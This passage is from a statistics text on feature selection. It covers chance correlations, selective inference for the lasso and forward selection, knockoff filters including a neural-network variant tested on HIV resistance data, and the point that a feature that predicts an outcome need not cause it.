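For 1,000 irrelevant features and 100 cases, t is 0.37, which is roughly the largest correlation that chance will produce. A more precise formula in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a median of about 0.34. With squared loss and standardised variables, these correlations are also the gradients in grafting's first round. A real feature with a correlation of 0.3 would typically rank behind two or three irrelevant ones. This is how grafting selected poor features from dataset C.

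Adding cases helps much more than removing candidates. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the threshold to 0.19, while cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers it only to 0.30. Adding every product of two features, the remedy for missed interactions, makes chance selection worse because it raises the threshold to about 0.51.

Selecting more features also makes a close fit by chance more likely. Fan and colleagues used the lasso to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. The lasso selected 25 of these, and the refitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values for the same people. Fan and colleagues then estimated that the best set of 23 features would fit pure noise with a median correlation of 0.99, so 0.92 was no better than chance. Only the models with two or three features fitted clearly better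 than noise.

This is a strict test, because the lasso does not search for the best-fitting set. In a simulation with 160 cases and 400 features, the lasso selected all four relevant features and 31 irrelevant ones, but its fit was below the benchmark for noise (0.84 compared with 0.88). A list that fails the test may therefore contain relevant features. Stopping the selection before the fit fell below the benchmark kept all four relevant features and only 11 irrelevant ones.

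### P-values for selected features

A *p-value* is the probability that a feature with no real effect would score at least as well as the feature being tested. The standard formulas assume that the analyst chose the feature before looking at the data. If a program chose it because it had the highest score, the p-value is too small.

Lockhart, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *A significance test for the lasso*, simulated 100 cases with ten features, none of them related to the target. They ran forward selection and applied a standard test to the first feature selected. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was about 39%, close to the 40% probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten independent tests gives a false positive. With 1,000 features, a false positive is almost certain, and the first feature selected typically has a correlation of 0.34 with the target and a p-value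 below 0.001.

One remedy is to select features on half of the cases and compute p-values on the other half. But each step then has less data, so real effects are easier to miss.

*Selective inference* uses all the cases both to select features and to test them, and corrects the p-value for the selection. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014) developed such tests for forward selection, least-angle regression and the lasso path in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*. To enter first, a feature must score higher than all the others, so the test compares its score only with results that would have led to the same selection.

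Suppose that, among uncorrelated features and 100 cases, the winner has a correlation of 0.34 and the runner-up has 0.32. These are 3.4 and 3.2 standard errors from zero. The uncorrected p-value is 0.0007. The corrected one is the probability of exceeding 3.4 given that the score exceeds 3.2:

P(Z > 3.4) / P(Z > 3.2) = 0.00034/0.00069 = 0.49,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The winner's narrow lead is thus no evidence of a real effect. If the runner-up had been only 2 standard errors from zero, the corrected p-value would have been 0.015.

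Tibshirani and colleagues applied the method to data on 67 men who had surgery for prostate cancer, with eight features and the level of the protein PSA as the target. By the standard test, the first four features to enter were significant at the 5% level. After correction, only the first two were, and the p-value of the third rose from 0.019 to 0.184. The correction keeps the features in the same order and changes only how much of the list the data support. It doesn't provide a simple rule for where to cut the list. One proposed rule limits the share of false selections, but its guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent, which they aren't here.

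The tests assume normally distributed errors. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, 2013) applies the same approach to the features the lasso selects at a fixed λ. Linear grafting with squared loss reaches the same solution as the lasso, so the method also applies to grafting's final set of features if the analyst chose λ in advance and used no l0 penalty. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) extends the approach to models such as logistic regression.

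The correction is not always needed. *In Defense of the Indefensible* (2017) shows that, under certain assumptions, the lasso almost always selects the same features from any sample, so ordinary p-values computed afterwards are valid. But these assumptions are hard to defend when there are many candidates and few cases, or when small changes in the data reverse the order of correlated features.

### A decoy for every feature

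*Knockoffs* limit the share of false selections in a list of selected features without using p-values. The method adds an artificial decoy for each feature and uses the decoys' ranks to estimate how many of the selected features were selected by chance.

1. Build a decoy for each feature without looking at the target. The decoy must have the same correlations with the other features as the original does.
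2. Rank the features and decoys together. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) uses the value of λ at which each enters the lasso path, and suggests the order of entry in forward selection as an alternative.
3. Give each pair a score W. Its size is the larger of the pair's two scores, and its sign is positive if the feature did better and negative if the decoy did.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which

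(1 + number of pairs with W ≤ −t) / (number of pairs with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the highest acceptable rate of false selections, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

This works because an irrelevant feature and its decoy are equally likely to score higher than the other. *Panning for Gold* (2016) explains that the number of decoys that outscore their features by at least t therefore estimates the number of irrelevant features that outscore their decoys by at least t. If 30 features and two decoys pass this threshold, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. The guarantee applies to the average over many datasets, so the share in any one list may be higher.

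Shuffling a column would not produce a fair decoy. In the example with three features, x₂ has no effect on y, but its covariance with y is 0.9 because it is correlated with x₁. A shuffled copy of x₂ would lose that correlation, so x₂ would easily rank above it. A proper decoy also has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so it has the same covariance with y as x₂.

But strong correlations between features also make the decoys resemble their originals. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, a standard construction gives each decoy a correlation of 0.8 with its own feature. The relevant feature x₁ then has only a small advantage over its decoy, and with few cases it may score below it.

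The added 1 in the formula also sets a minimum length for the list. Even if no decoy passes, the estimated share is 1 divided by the number of features selected, so with q = 5% the method selects at least 20 features or none. Omitting the 1 gives a slightly less conservative version.

A feature counts as irrelevant here if it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known. Suppressors and both drugs in the earlier example are therefore relevant. But if the data include temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column is irrelevant because the other already contains the same information, so selecting either counts as an error.

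The guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. According to *SelectPFN* (2026), the original knockoffs require a linear model with normal errors and at least as many cases as features. A later version, *model-X knockoffs*, allows any relationship between the features and the target but requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Model-X knockoffs remain valid with any ranking method that treats features and decoys alike, but the choice of method affects how many real features are found. For example, if y = x₁x₂, linear grafting would select nothing, so it would make no false selections but would miss both real features.

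### Knockoffs with a neural network

Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, use a neural network to rank the features and decoys. The network's penalty is

λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ᵃ,

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the vector of first-layer weights for input j. With a = 1, this is the group lasso, and smaller values of a bring it closer to counting features. Instead of choosing one setting, the program draws new values of λ and a at random after every 25 or 50 training steps. It records each ‖wⱼ‖ just before the change and averages the results over the whole run. The score W is the feature's average minus its decoy's. An l2 penalty on the later layers stops the network from avoiding this penalty by rescaling its weights.

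The first simulation had 20,000 cases and 500 features, every fifth of which was relevant. When the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.8, the highest tested, GRIP2 found more of the relevant features than the other methods did. All the methods kept the share of false selections within the target. This was expected because the features were normally distributed with a known covariance and the decoys were exact.

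A second test used real measurements from smartphone sensors with a simulated outcome. The distribution of the features was unknown, so the decoys were only approximate. GRIP2 stayed within the target error rate, but rankings from the lasso path and from DeepPINK, an earlier network method, often exceeded it. Before the test, Zou and Tian grouped features with correlations above about 0.9 and kept one from each group, so the results are weak evidence about near-copies.

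They also looked for HIV mutations associated with resistance to seven drugs, treating a published list of mutation positions as the correct answer. The table gives averages over the seven drugs and 50 runs per drug, with a target of 5% false selections. MALD ranks inputs by the network's gradients. Stability is the average Jaccard index between selections from different runs.

| Ranking method | Known positions found (%) | False selections (%) | Stability |
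|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2 | 4.3 | 0.533 |
| Lasso path | 19.1 | 3.7 | 0.514 |
| SHAP | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.729 |
| MALD | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.961 |
| DeepPINK | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 |

DeepPINK was perfectly stable only because it never selected anything. GRIP2 found more known positions than the lasso path for four drugs, fewer for two and the same share for one. Its rate of false selections averaged below 5% but was higher for four of the seven drugs, reaching 7.9% for one. Some of these apparent errors could be real mutations missing from the published list.

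The HIV results are weak evidence for deep networks because the network tested had a single hidden unit. The test also used the original kind of knockoffs, whose guarantee requires the scores to depend on the data only through the products between columns. A lasso satisfies this condition, but a nonlinear network trained on individual cases generally doesn't, so the theory doesn't guarantee the 5% limit for GRIP2 here.

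### Prediction and cause

Even a feature that passes all these tests may have no effect on the outcome. The classifier in the hospital example predicts infection partly from temperature. If a patient's temperature is two standard deviations above average and a drug lowers it to average, the output falls from 3 to 0, but the patient is still infected. Temperature predicts infection because infection causes fever. Haufe and colleagues warn against mistaking a predictor for a cause, using the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour would not change the condition.

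Changing a column in the data can also affect the model differently from changing the corresponding quantity in the world. In the suppressor example, raising x₂ alone in the data lowers the output x₁ − x₂ without affecting y. If the noise η itself rises, both features rise by the same amount, so neither the output nor y changes.

A low rank doesn't show that a feature has no effect, either. Suppose a vaccine prevents infection only by raising antibody levels, and a hospital records both vaccination and antibody level. Once the model includes antibody level, vaccination adds nothing to its predictions, so grafting may leave it out, and it is irrelevant by the definition knockoffs use. Yet vaccinating more patients would prevent infections. The ranking can't show this, so researchers would need an experiment or other knowledge of how the variables affect one another.
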